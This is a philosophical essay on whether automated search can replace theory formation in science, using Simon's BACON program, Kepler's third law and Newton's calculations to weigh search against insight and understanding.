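# Search and Insight in Scientific Discovery: Can Automated Search Replace Theory Formation?

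## What search, insight and theory mean, and what is in dispute

Scientific discovery is the process by which people arrive at new facts, laws and theories about the world. Some discoveries come from trying many possibilities and keeping whatever works, and others from working out why something happens and deducing what else must follow. Computers have made it much easier to try many possibilities, and programs now find proofs, molecules and designs for experiments that no person had thought of. This gives new weight to the old question, in philosophy and psychology, of whether enough search can replace theory formation. It also raises the question of how people form theories. Scientists often credit a flash of insight, but some psychologists hold that the flash is only a quick search through memory.

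A bicycle lock with four dials can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The *search space* is the set of all candidates a search could try, which for the lock is the 10,000 settings from 0000 to 9999. *Brute-force search* means trying the candidates one after another with little or no idea of which are promising. At two seconds a setting, a thief would need at most about five and a half hours. *Guided search* uses rules of thumb, learned patterns or partial results to decide what to try next. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit, the thief can solve the dials one by one in at most forty trials. A *representation* consists of the variables, concepts and operations in which someone states a problem, and it determines the search space. Treating the combination as a birthday rather than as any four-digit number cuts the candidates from 10,000 to 366, but if the owner picked the digits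 at random, the right setting is probably not among them.

An *empirical regularity* is a pattern that fits the data without explaining why it holds. People who live by the sea know that high tide comes roughly fifty minutes later each day, and they can plan around that without knowing the cause. A *theory* is a connected set of concepts and principles that explains known regularities and yields predictions about new kinds of case. The theory of gravitation explains the tide's daily delay by the Moon, which also crosses the sky about fifty minutes later each day, and the same principles predict the path of a comet. *Insight* is seeing a problem in a new way that makes its solution or explanation clear, often suddenly. Someone adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 may notice that 1 and 100 make 101, that 2 and 99 do too, and that there are fifty such pairs, so one multiplication can replace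 ninety-nine additions.

### How fast a search space grows

The lock is small. Search spaces in science usually are not, because the candidates have parts and the options multiply with every part. Take formulas built from three variables and the four operations of arithmetic. With one operation there are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 of them. A formula with *n* operations has *n* places for an operation, *n* + 1 places for a variable, and a number of possible bracketings that mathematicians call the *n*th Catalan number, *C*ₙ (1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on). The total is

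*C*ₙ × 4ⁿ × 3ⁿ⁺¹

| Operations | Possible formulas | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | under a millionth of a second |
| 3 | 25,920 | under a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 5 | about 31 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 10 | about 3 × 10¹⁵ | 36 days |
| 15 | about 4.5 × 10²³ | 14 million years |

This count treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* as different formulas. Removing such duplicates would reduce the total, but the growth would still be exponential. At around ten operations, each further operation multiplies the total by more than forty, so a computer a thousand times faster could extend the search by fewer than two operations in the same time.

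Knowing something about the problem can narrow the search much further. Suppose the three variables are the length of a pendulum, the strength of gravity and the mass of the bob, and the formula sought is for the square of the time that a small swing takes. Length is measured in metres, gravity in metres per second squared and mass in kilograms, and the answer must be in seconds squared. Only length divided by gravity, multiplied by some plain number, has those units. This rules out mass before anyone has timed a swing, and a single measurement supplies the number. But somebody first had to think of using physical dimensions to constrain formulas, and to choose those three variables while leaving out irrelevant ones such as the bob's colour.

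### Finding, explaining and having an idea

People arguing about search tend to conflate three questions: whether search can find true results, whether it can produce explanations, and whether human insight is a kind of search.

*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a case that shows the gap between finding a solution and explaining it. Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, worked with two colleagues and used a program to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that distant collisions send out. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such designs for twenty to thirty years. The program found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. The physicists could confirm by calculation that the designs worked, but after half a year of analysis they still could not say why.

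It would be odd to deny that this was a discovery, and human science has similar cases. *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, by Duede and Friedman, gives the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed that one patch of sky was producing regular bursts on a radio telescope's chart recorder. She called the marks "scruff" and could not explain them. They came from the first known pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that discovery does not depend on understanding. On their account, it requires either revealing an anomaly or solving a well-specified problem whose solution had been out of reach, and a machine can do both. That seems right, though "discovery" then means less than many scientists would like.

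Similarly, a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Centaur is a language model that psychologists trained further on more than 10 million choices, made by about 60,000 people in 160 experimental tasks. It predicted those choices better than the specialised models for each task. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept this result but deny that it leads towards a theory of the mind, because Centaur contains no proposed mechanism of thought. They add that it could learn to fit data no human would produce, such as better memory for long lists of words than for short ones. No serious theory of memory is compatible with such data. This is a good objection to calling Centaur a theory, but not to the accuracy of its predictions.

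Whether human insight is a kind of search is a question about people, and neither answer would settle what machines can find. But if insight is a kind of search, then some search produces explanations, because people produce them.

### Popper and Simon

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers before the 1930s mostly used "discovery" to mean the whole of successful inquiry, so almost any treatise on scientific method was also about discovery. Karl Popper separated discovery from testing. His book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* has a slightly misleading title, since its logic is a logic of testing.

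Popper's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, starts from induction, the step from particular observations to a general law. No number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. A principle that licensed the step would itself be general, so justifying it from experience would take a further principle, and so on without end. Popper therefore held that scientists put a theory forward, deduce predictions from it and compare these with experiment, rather than deriving the theory from data. A false prediction refutes the theory, which otherwise stands for the time being. Where the theory came from does not affect this testing, and Popper left that question to psychology. He thought that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas" and that every discovery contained "an irrational element", and he quoted Einstein's view that only intuition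 reaches the most universal laws. He offered this view "for what it is worth" and said that the book's arguments did not depend on it.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found the field of AI, thought that scientific ideas have fairly ordinary origins. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that discovery needs no theory of its own, because scientists use heuristic search, as chess players and diagnosing physicians do. Heuristic search is guided search through a problem space, which consists of the possible states of a problem and the moves between them. Scientists search several such spaces, including spaces of hypotheses, experiments, instruments and representations. Simon considered insight to be the familiar process of recognition. A trained memory holds a great many patterns, and a cue brings up the knowledge associated with it. He explained surprise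 the same way in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, since only someone with expectations can notice that an observation violates them.

Simon's most instructive example comes from his own work. In a book, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth exactly twice and a twelfth three times. He came across figures like these perhaps as early as 1936 and explained them in 1954. He first noticed that the fractions are 1/(1×2), 1/(2×3) and 1/(3×4), so the share of words that occur *i* times is 1/(*i*(*i*+1)). This was only an empirical regularity, so he worked backward from it to find a mechanism. The fractions looked like expressions from probability theory, and he searched a table of integrals in which he vaguely remembered seeing something similar. At some point he pictured the words used once, twice, three times and so on as a cascade of pools, each staying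 level because water runs in from the pool above as fast as it runs out below. The levels hold if the chance that a writer reuses a word is proportional to how often the writer has already used it.

Simon saw no magic in this, and pointed out that three other researchers had reached closely related models before he published. He also conceded that he had not explained the cascade, which had come to mind and helped.

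Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, presents Simon as an early champion of the rationality of discovery against Popper. This is fair but incomplete, because Popper denied that there was a *logical* method of discovery and Simon never claimed one. Simon's heuristics improve a scientist's chances but guarantee nothing, and he called science a gambling game. Popper left the origin of ideas to empirical psychology, which is what Simon was doing. The "irrational element" remains in dispute, and I think the disagreement is about where new representations come from. Simon's answer was that people search for these as well. His account of the steps that follow the cascade is convincing, but for the arrival of the cascade he offered only a promise of further research. He also observed that discoveries of the first magnitude must often wait for someone to find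 an effective representation.

Simon also relied heavily on programs such as BACON that recover known laws from data, but this evidence has the same gap. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) warn in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that the people who build such programs already know what the programs should find, and may build in that knowledge, even unconsciously, when they choose the representation.

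### A test for understanding

Judging whether a result came with an explanation requires a standard for what counts as understanding the result. Carl Hempel, an influential theorist of scientific explanation, thought understanding was merely psychological and of no interest to philosophy. Krenn and colleagues reply with a thought experiment about an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. The oracle would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how the predictions came about.

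One definition of scientific understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current wording, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. A theory is intelligible if the scientists in question have the skills to use it. The test is whether they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed can makes the particles move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

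Simon's account of word frequencies passes too. Anyone who understands the mechanism can see roughly why a writer who introduces new words at a higher rate will end up with a larger share of words that occur only once. The formula alone doesn't show this. Questions about what would happen if something were different are also central to a closely related test, which *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) applies to machines and other artefacts as well as to natural phenomena.

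De Regt and colleagues treat the no-calculation test as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and they think it fits the physical sciences best. The test needs some adapting for mathematics. Every correct proof shows that a theorem is true, and some also show why, for instance by deriving it from the property that defines the objects. A mathematician who has such a proof should be able to say which assumption is crucial and what would go wrong without it.

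One of Krenn's own results passes this test. In 2017, physicists analysed a computer-designed experiment and found a new way to entangle photons, that is, to link their quantum states. They worked out the principle behind it and can now apply that principle elsewhere without running the program. The detector designs have so far failed the test. These cases suggest that understanding can come some time after a result, or not at all.

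The test is harder to apply to a machine, because "without exact calculations" is a strange requirement for something that calculates so easily. Krenn and colleagues therefore proposed a version based on teaching. A person or a machine explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher has understood the theory. Krenn and Champion admit that the procedure is too slow to use on a large scale. It also assumes that a human student can follow the explanation. In 2022 Krenn and his co-authors believed that this should always be possible, no matter how far ahead the machine was. By 2026 Krenn and Champion were no longer certain that people would ever fully understand the solutions of a system with superhuman intelligence.

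## Kepler's third law, found by an astronomer, by students and by a program

Kepler's third law links a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. If *D* is the average distance, in units of the Earth's distance, and *P* is the period in years, the law is *D*³ = *P*². The German astronomer Johannes Kepler found it in 1618. Students in a psychology laboratory have since found it too, and so has a program that Simon helped to develop. If students and a short program can make a discovery that made an astronomer famous, then perhaps discovery is ordinary problem solving, as Simon held. His critics reply that the hard part was already done when the students and the program started.

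The law is easy to check. Notebook Archive's *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (2019) lists modern values for the planets, and those for Mars round to a distance of 1.524 and a period of 1.881. The cube of 1.524 is 3.540 and the square of 1.881 is 3.538, a difference due mostly to rounding. Kepler could not explain why distance and period should be related in this way, but Newton did later in the century.

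### How Kepler worked

Kepler started from Nicolaus Copernicus's 1543 model, which put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth one of six planets. Six planets have five gaps between them, and there are exactly five Platonic solids, whose faces are identical regular polygons. According to Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Kepler realised on 19 July 1595 that the solids might account for the gaps. He pictured each planet on its own sphere, with one solid between each sphere and the next. The solid's corners touched the outer sphere and its faces touched the inner one.

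This idea could be tested against the planets' distances from the Sun. The sphere around a cube is √3, or about 1.73, times as wide as the sphere inside it. Kepler put the cube between Saturn and Jupiter, whose distances have a ratio of about 1.83. The tetrahedron, between Jupiter and Mars, required a ratio of 3, but the actual ratio is about 3.4. Because a planet's distance from the Sun varies, Kepler could give the spheres some thickness, which reduced the errors but did not remove them. The mathematician Terence Tao put the remaining error at roughly 10 percent in Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026).

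Kepler had hoped that better data would confirm the scheme. The best data belonged to Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who had spent decades recording the planets with the naked eye from an island observatory. Earlier astronomers had mostly observed planets in a few favourable positions, while Tycho followed them along their whole paths. The historian Thomas Kuhn, in *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy*, puts the usual error of Tycho's planetary positions at about 4 arcminutes (a fifteenth of a degree) and says this was more than twice as accurate as the best ancient work. Tao's figure of ten times looks too high beside Kuhn's. Tycho released his records only a little at a time. According to Tao, Kepler eventually copied them without permission and then had to fight Tycho's heirs over them.

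The records gave directions in the sky but no distances. To work out the orbit of Mars from them, Kepler relied on Mars returning to the same place every 687 days. After that time the Earth is about six weeks short of completing two orbits, so two sightings made 687 days apart show Mars at the same point in space from two different places. Mars is where the two lines of sight cross. This method requires knowing the Earth's orbit, so Kepler had to determine that first.

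Kepler first tried circles. One circular orbit matched Tycho's directions to within about 2 arcminutes on the dates when Mars stood opposite the Sun, but it put Mars at the wrong distances. When Kepler corrected the distances, errors of up to 8 arcminutes appeared in the directions. By Kuhn's figures, an ancient astronomer could have blamed an error of that size on the observations, but it was twice what Tycho's instruments allowed. Kepler gave up the circle. Mars repeatedly turned out to lie inside it at the sides, so he tried flattened curves, including an egg shape, and finally an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He published the ellipse in 1609, together with a second law, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This was guided search, as the previous section used the term, because Kepler used the errors of each curve to decide how to change it.

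Kepler published his third law in *Harmonices Mundi* (1619), which compares the motions of the planets with geometrical figures and musical intervals. He gave the Earth the notes mi, fa and mi, which he connected with the misery and famine of life on it. The law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to its period, appears almost as an aside. Kepler recorded that the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, but not what made him try that particular relation. By his account, he rejected it after a mistake in the calculation and returned to it on 15 May. It then agreed so well with his seventeen years of work on Tycho's observations that, he wrote, "at first I believed I was dreaming". A computer would have saved him those ten weeks by avoiding the mistake.

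### How BACON reaches the law

BACON is a series of programs that Pat Langley, Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, and they named it after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted science to build up from observations. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, describe how the fourth version finds the third law in a table with one row per planet and columns for distance and period. Three of its rules do most of the work:

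1. If a quantity has the same value in every row, record this as a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
3. If one quantity rises while the other falls, multiply them.

Each new quantity becomes another column, and the rules apply to it as they do to the original columns. The table below shows these steps for the distances Kepler used in 1618, as Heeffer gives them, and modern periods.

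| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.611 | 0.625 | 1.007 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.177 | 0.852 | 1.003 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.001 |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 11.863 | 0.438 | 2.279 | 0.999 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.447 | 0.323 | 3.071 | 0.992 |

Distance *D* and period *P* rise together, so the program divides them. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies again and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet to within 1 percent. The program needs no knowledge of planets to do this, and with a few more rules of a similar kind it also recovered Ohm's law and the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.

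BACON finds *D*³/*P*² in three steps. Written out with single multiplications and divisions, the formula has four operations, and by the counting rule in the previous section there are 114,688 formulas of that length in two variables. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and found that, with the limit on complexity set just high enough to reach Kepler's law, only ten relations were possible. One run took about 0.03 seconds. But once somebody has narrowed the problem down to these two columns, brute force is enough, because a modern computer could also try all 114,688 formulas in a moment and would only have to throw out trivial constants such as *D*/*D*.

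The data were also cleaner than Kepler's. The first version of BACON worked on three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and Heeffer notes that its developers said they had contrived these numbers to fit the law. In the 1981 paper, Simon and colleagues used a table of the six real planets that, in their words, "might have been gathered by Kepler". Kepler could hardly have gathered these figures. For all five planets other than the Earth, they give the same value of *D*³/*P*² to within ten parts in a million, while the values from Kepler's distances differ by up to 1.5 percent. Jupiter's period is also about a week too long. It looks as though someone calculated the figures from the law. Even with Kepler's real distances, though, a program with a tolerance of 1 percent would still stop at *D*³/*P*², because the earlier columns vary so widely.

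### Students with the same numbers

BACON shows that simple rules are enough to find the law in a table, but not that people use such rules. Qin and Simon tested whether people do in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave fourteen people numbers equivalent to Kepler's distances and periods and asked for a law to summarise them. The columns had no meaningful labels, and Qin and Simon did not tell the participants that the numbers related to planets. They recorded the participants on tape as they worked.

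Four of the fourteen students found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They searched mainly by trying one kind of formula after another against the numbers, using rules of thumb that resembled BACON's. Qin and Simon saw no special creative process in the successful attempts. They concluded that people intelligent enough to do well at a good university could rediscover the law under conditions "rather similar to those of the original discoverer".

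The conclusion about creativity seems justified for the task they set. The claim about similar conditions is much harder to accept. The participants knew that a law existed and that it involved only these two columns, yet nine of the fourteen did not come close to finding it. Kepler was convinced that the planets followed some mathematical order, but he had to find out which quantities it connected.

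Classroom versions of the discovery also depend on what the teacher has prepared. A physics teacher at Quest University in Canada, who describes the lesson in *Deriving Kepler's Laws as Kepler Did*, gave students a simulation of a planet's orbit that produced noisy observations. The teacher did not mention Kepler or say how many laws there were, and after three and a half hours the students wrote all three on the board. However, they had a list of suggestions for what to try, and they could change the star, the planet and the orbit, while Kepler could only observe the one solar system he had.

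A good choice of graph makes the search almost unnecessary. If the axes show the logarithms of distance and period, any law in which one quantity is a power of the other becomes a straight line whose slope is the power. On his blog, Of Particular Significance (2022), the physicist Matt Strassler has readers plot the planets this way and read off a slope of 2/3, which is the third law. Readers make this graph after working through a series of posts on the Earth's shape and spin and the layout of the planets, and that earlier work is harder.

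### Where distance and period came from

The main objection to BACON is about those earlier stages. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, point out that the program received each planet's period and distance from the Sun, while Kepler started with a list of positions as seen from the Earth at different times. He had to pick out the right variables, relying on his belief in mathematical harmony and on Copernicus's theory, which was still controversial. Vulpiani and Baldovin (2019), in *Effective Equations in complex systems*, had made the same comparison and concluded that no mechanical procedure chooses good variables.

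The figures for Venus show how much theory the two columns contain. Seen from the Earth, Venus reappears as an evening star about every 584 days and takes an average of one year to go round the zodiac, the same as the Sun. Nothing in the sky takes 225 days. Getting that figure requires assuming that the Earth also goes round the Sun, once every 365 days, and that Venus gains a lap on it every 584 days (1/365 + 1/584 is about 1/225). The distance depends on the same assumption. When Venus appears farthest from the Sun, at about 46 degrees, the line of sight just touches its orbit, so the Sun, Venus and the Earth form a right-angled triangle. Venus's distance from the Sun is therefore the sine of 46 degrees, or about 0.72, times the Earth's. An astronomer who believed that everything circled the Earth had no reason to calculate either number, and could not have filled in the row for Venus that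 BACON started with.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, made this a general criticism of AI programs that start from representations prepared by hand, with BACON as one of their examples. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, argue that such programs solve only the "easy problem" of science, which is finding the best answer to a question somebody has already specified. The "hard problem" is working out what the question should be. BACON's developers did try to start from something closer to observation. According to Heeffer, the third version was given the angles between each planet and a fixed star, and used them to work out how fast the planet moved. But these angles were measured from the Sun, whereas astronomers observe from Earth.

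Simon answered that scientific discovery is incremental, and that an explanation of one discovery "must take everything that has gone before as initial conditions". Like BACON, Kepler started from someone else's idea that the Earth moves. He took it from Copernicus, along with rough distances and periods. By 1618 he had a good table of both, and Heeffer agrees that the distances given to BACON were practically the same as Kepler's.

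Simon thought that people find new representations by search too, and BACON does a little of this. Simon and colleagues describe a simulated experiment with five blocks, A to E, in which a spring joins two blocks at a time and the program receives their accelerations. The ratio of the accelerations is constant for any pair. It is 1.20 for A with B and 0.80 for A with C. The program attaches these numbers to B and C as a new property. When it then pairs B with C, the ratio is 0.667, which is 0.80 divided by 1.20, so the new numbers also account for pairs that were not used to define them. The property is mass, which was not in the data. But the programmers had chosen to record the accelerations of pairs of blocks, and they had told the program that a block stays the same when it changes places in a pair.

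Simon and colleagues admitted that BACON had never found anything unknown to science, and that until such a program did, people could say its programmers had supplied the knowledge. They knew of no formal way to settle the matter. They looked through the program for assumptions made to fit particular cases and judged it reasonably free of them.

Simon's reply works for the third law alone, since BACON reproduces the last step from roughly where Kepler stood in 1618. But the reply also means that the result shows much less. Most of the difficulty lay in the earlier steps, which were the work of Copernicus, Tycho and Kepler himself, who spent years studying the orbit of Mars. BACON takes all of those steps as initial conditions, so its success is no evidence that search could have produced them.

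Heeffer objects even to the last step. BACON starts with data and looks for a pattern, whereas Kepler usually started with a proportion that he thought God might have used and then checked it against the data. His work on refraction, the bending of light as it enters water or glass, is a well-documented example. Kepler drew a diagram of the light rays and tested eleven ratios of lengths in it, hoping to find one that stayed the same at every angle. None of them did, although the correct ratio was in the same diagram. Heeffer infers that Kepler found the third law in a similar way. That is plausible, but his conclusion that working upward from data does "not at all" fit the discovery is too strong for the evidence. He accepts Simon's larger claim that discovery is problem solving, but disagrees about the kind of search involved.

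### Why a close fit was not enough

A program that generates formulas and checks them against data needs a way to tell which ones to believe. The history of astronomy shows that the obvious criterion, closeness of fit, can be badly misleading.

Claudius Ptolemy, working in Egypt in the second century, had each planet travel on a small circle whose centre moved along a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers refined this model for more than a thousand years. Tao and Patel both say that Copernicus's model was less accurate than Ptolemy's. Historians of astronomy tend to rate it more favourably. Owen Gingerich, who examined almanacs calculated from the two models, found errors of similar size in both, and they could reach several degrees for Mars. Either way, accuracy was not a reason to prefer Copernicus's model in 1543. Predictions improved greatly only with Kepler's ellipses, more than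 sixty years later.

Some evidence even seemed to count against Copernicus. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, but nobody could see this shift. The Greeks had raised the same objection against Aristarchus, who proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC. The only answer was that the stars were enormously far away, which is true but seemed absurd at the time. But in Copernicus's model, planets farther from the Sun take longer to go round it, and without that pattern nobody would have thought to look for the third law.

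Data can also fit a wrong law perfectly. Ptolemy published a table of how much light bends when it passes from air into water. For rays arriving at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, he gives angles in the water of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5 degrees, and each later increase is also exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer showed that a simple quadratic formula reproduces every entry. The true law uses sines, and the real angles are less regular. Ptolemy, or someone after him, had evidently smoothed the measurements to follow a pattern familiar from astronomical tables. A program looking for the closest fit would have found the quadratic formula instead of the sine law.

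Heeffer also found a rival to the third law in BACON's first data set. The formula *P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 3/5 gives periods of exactly 1, 8 and 27 for distances of 1, 4 and 9. He asks why BACON did not find this law, and suspects that its developers had set up the rules to reach Kepler's. The example is less damaging to BACON than he thinks, because a quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can fit any three planets at different distances. A fourth planet at a distance of 16 would distinguish the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69.

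The most famous false lead was the Titius-Bode rule, which the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode put forward in the eighteenth century. It gives a planet's distance as 0.4 + 0.3*k*, where *k* is 0 for Mercury, 1 for Venus, and doubles at each place after that. The rule gives 0.7 for Venus (actually 0.72), 1.0 for the Earth, 1.6 for Mars (1.52), 5.2 for Jupiter (5.20) and 10.0 for Saturn (9.54). Jupiter fits only if the place at 2.8 is left empty.

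In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2 AU from the Sun, close to the rule's prediction of 19.6. In 1801 another astronomer found Ceres at 2.77, where the rule predicted a planet but none was known, and this looked like a second success at the time. Ceres turned out to be one of a great many small bodies, and *A skeptical Bode's law lab* (2024), an exercise for physics students, counts the asteroid belt among the rule's failures. The rule broke down in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune at 30.1 instead of the predicted 38.8.

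Kepler's law does hold for Neptune. It predicts an orbital period of 164.9 years, and the actual period is 164.8. Tao thinks Kepler was rather lucky with the third law, because six planets are too few for a reliable conclusion, and suggests that Kepler gave it so little prominence because he sensed this. But Kepler does not sound doubtful in his remark about dreaming. The six planets were also better evidence than their number suggests. Saturn is about 25 times as far from the Sun as Mercury, and the law gives each of Kepler's distances to within about 0.3 percent with only the power to adjust. The Titius-Bode rule has a starting value, a step and a doubling to adjust, makes an exception for Mercury, and still misses Mars and Saturn by about 5 percent.

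Kepler's law can also be tested on systems that played no part in its discovery. Jupiter's moon Europa is 1.59 times as far from Jupiter as its neighbour Io. By the law, Europa should take twice as long to orbit Jupiter, and it does. Heeffer holds that the third law is a law of physics because it fits into a wider theory, which the Titius-Bode rule never did. That surely describes how physicists see it now, but no such theory existed in 1618.

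### Kepler as a language model

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Tao that Kepler was a "high temperature LLM". The temperature of a large language model is the setting that determines how often it produces an unlikely next word. In Patel's view, Kepler spent twenty years trying odd relationships between planets, solids and musical notes. Most of them made no sense, but he could check them against Tycho's data, and one was what Newton needed. Patel suggested that AI systems could do the same in every field and leave the explanations for later.

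Tao agreed that Kepler must have gone through many ideas, including unpublished ones, but said they needed an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop". People celebrate the moment a scientist has an idea, but he thought Tycho's patient data collection deserved as much credit, because Kepler could not have got his results from less precise data. He also doubted that a shortage of hypotheses still holds science back. AI has made them almost effortless to produce, and many journals report more AI-generated submissions than human reviewers can handle.

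Kepler's own words give Patel some support. After the eleven failures with refraction, he wrote that he had been following "an almost blind plan of enquiry" and had called upon luck. But all eleven candidates were ratios of lines in a single diagram, chosen because he expected such a ratio to stay constant. His orbits for Mars were even less random, since each one corrected the errors of the last. Kepler considered a wide range of things to compare with the planets, but a much narrower range of ideas once he was working on a particular problem.

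Tycho's data also did not separate good ideas from bad as cleanly as Patel's account requires. The Platonic solids did not quite fit the data, yet Kepler returned to them in *Harmonices Mundi*, the book that contains the third law. Patel himself acknowledged that it can take decades or even millennia to confirm a correct theory, and that a wrong one may predict better in the meantime. He and Tao discussed how anyone would recognise an important new concept among millions of papers written by AI. Tao said that much of it comes down to the test of time, because the value of an idea depends partly on what other people later do with it. He did not expect that a machine could learn to make this judgement the way it can learn to solve problems with checkable answers. Kepler could use Tycho's observations to confirm that the third law held for six planets, but not to learn that it would matter more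 than everything else in the book.

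## Newton and the Moon: how scarce calculation shaped a theory

Kepler's third law owes much of its importance to Isaac Newton, who used it almost seventy years later as evidence for a theory of gravity. Newton had to do every calculation by hand. His work on the Moon is a good case for testing two opposed arguments about how a shortage of computing power affects the way people form theories.

One argument is that a shortage of calculation stalls theories. A law of gravity yields no predictions about the Moon until someone calculates how the Moon would move under it. If that calculation is too long to finish, observations of the Moon can neither support nor refute the law, and astronomers have little reason to trust it. A rough calculation may even do harm, because when it disagrees with the observations, nobody knows whether the error lies in the law or in the approximation.

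The other argument is that scarce calculation forces people to form theories. Someone who cannot compute each case separately has to find a principle that covers them all. The AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) makes a similar point about programs in *The Bitter Lesson*. He writes that if computing power were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve them. But computing power keeps growing, and in chess and Go, programs that searched on a huge scale beat programs built on human understanding. Sutton does not discuss Newton, but his argument would suggest that someone with a fast computer has less reason to look for a law of gravity. However, a chess program starts with the complete rules of the game, while Newton was still trying to find the rules that govern gravity.

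### What Newton could calculate by hand

Newton was a gifted and almost compulsive calculator. One of his main tools was the infinite series, a sum with endlessly many terms that shrink fast enough for the first few to give a good answer. For example, the natural logarithm of 1.1 is

0.1 − 0.1²/2 + 0.1³/3 − 0.1⁴/4 + 0.1⁵/5 − …

These five terms give 0.095310, which is right to six decimal places. In 1665, aged 22, Newton worked out logarithms this way to more than fifty places. He later wrote that he was ashamed to say how far he had carried these calculations, having had nothing else to do at the time.

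He could also solve equations that no simple formula solves. His own example was *x*³ − 2*x* − 5 = 0. Trying *x* = 2 gives −1, so the answer is slightly larger. Writing it as 2 + *p* turns the equation into *p*³ + 6*p*² + 10*p* = 1. Because *p* is small, its square and cube can be ignored, which leaves *p* ≈ 0.1. Treating the error in 2.1 the same way gives 2.0946, and one more round gives 2.09455147, correct to seven decimal places.

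Astronomers needed this kind of method to find a planet's position on a given date from Kepler's area rule. They had to solve an equation of the form *x* − *e* sin *x* = *t*, where *t* grows steadily with time and *e* measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. The only way to get *x* is to guess and correct. Many astronomers preferred geometric constructions that gave the position directly. *Closing the Loop*, by the philosopher of science George Smith, lists seven methods of calculating orbits that Newton knew by 1680. All of them used ellipses, but only Kepler's and that of the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks used the area rule. The seven were about equally accurate, to within five arcminutes or so.

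So a better fit could not have shown which method was right. Even the evidence for elliptical orbits was weaker than it looked. The orbit of Mars is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, and Newton told the astronomer Edmond Halley that Kepler had only guessed it was an ellipse.

### From the third law to the inverse square

Newton's first addition was a different idea of what needed explaining. Kepler had thought that a planet needs something to push it along its path. Under Newton's principle of inertia, a body stays at rest or moves straight ahead at a steady speed unless a force changes this (*Principia*, 1687, quoted in Nauenberg, 2015). A planet therefore needs no push along its path, only a pull to bend the path into a curve. Nauenberg notes that the physicist Robert Hooke had formulated the same concepts and discussed them with Newton in letters in 1679.

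With inertia and force in hand, the step from Kepler's third law is short, at least for circular orbits. Suppose a planet moves at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r* around the Sun. In a short time *t*, inertia alone would take it a distance *vt* along a straight line touching the circle. By Pythagoras's theorem it would then be √(*r*² + *v*²*t*²) from the Sun, which for small *t* is about *v*²*t*²/2*r* too far. Since the planet is still on the circle, it must have fallen that distance towards the Sun. A body with steady acceleration *a* falls *at*²/2, so

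*a* = *v*²/*r*

The planet travels 2π*r* in one period *T*. Its speed is therefore 2π*r*/*T*, and its acceleration is 4π²*r*/*T*². By Kepler's law, *T*² = *kr*³, where *k* is the same for every planet. Substituting this gives

*a* = 4π²/(*kr*²)

so the acceleration falls off as the square of the distance. Jupiter, for instance, is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth and takes 11.86 years to go round. The formula 4π²*r*/*T*² makes its acceleration 5.20/11.86², or 0.037, of the Earth's, and 1/5.20² is also 0.037.

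Hooke, Halley and the architect Christopher Wren all had the inverse-square law by 1684, but they could not work out which orbit such a force would produce. Hooke, and later Halley, asked Newton this question.

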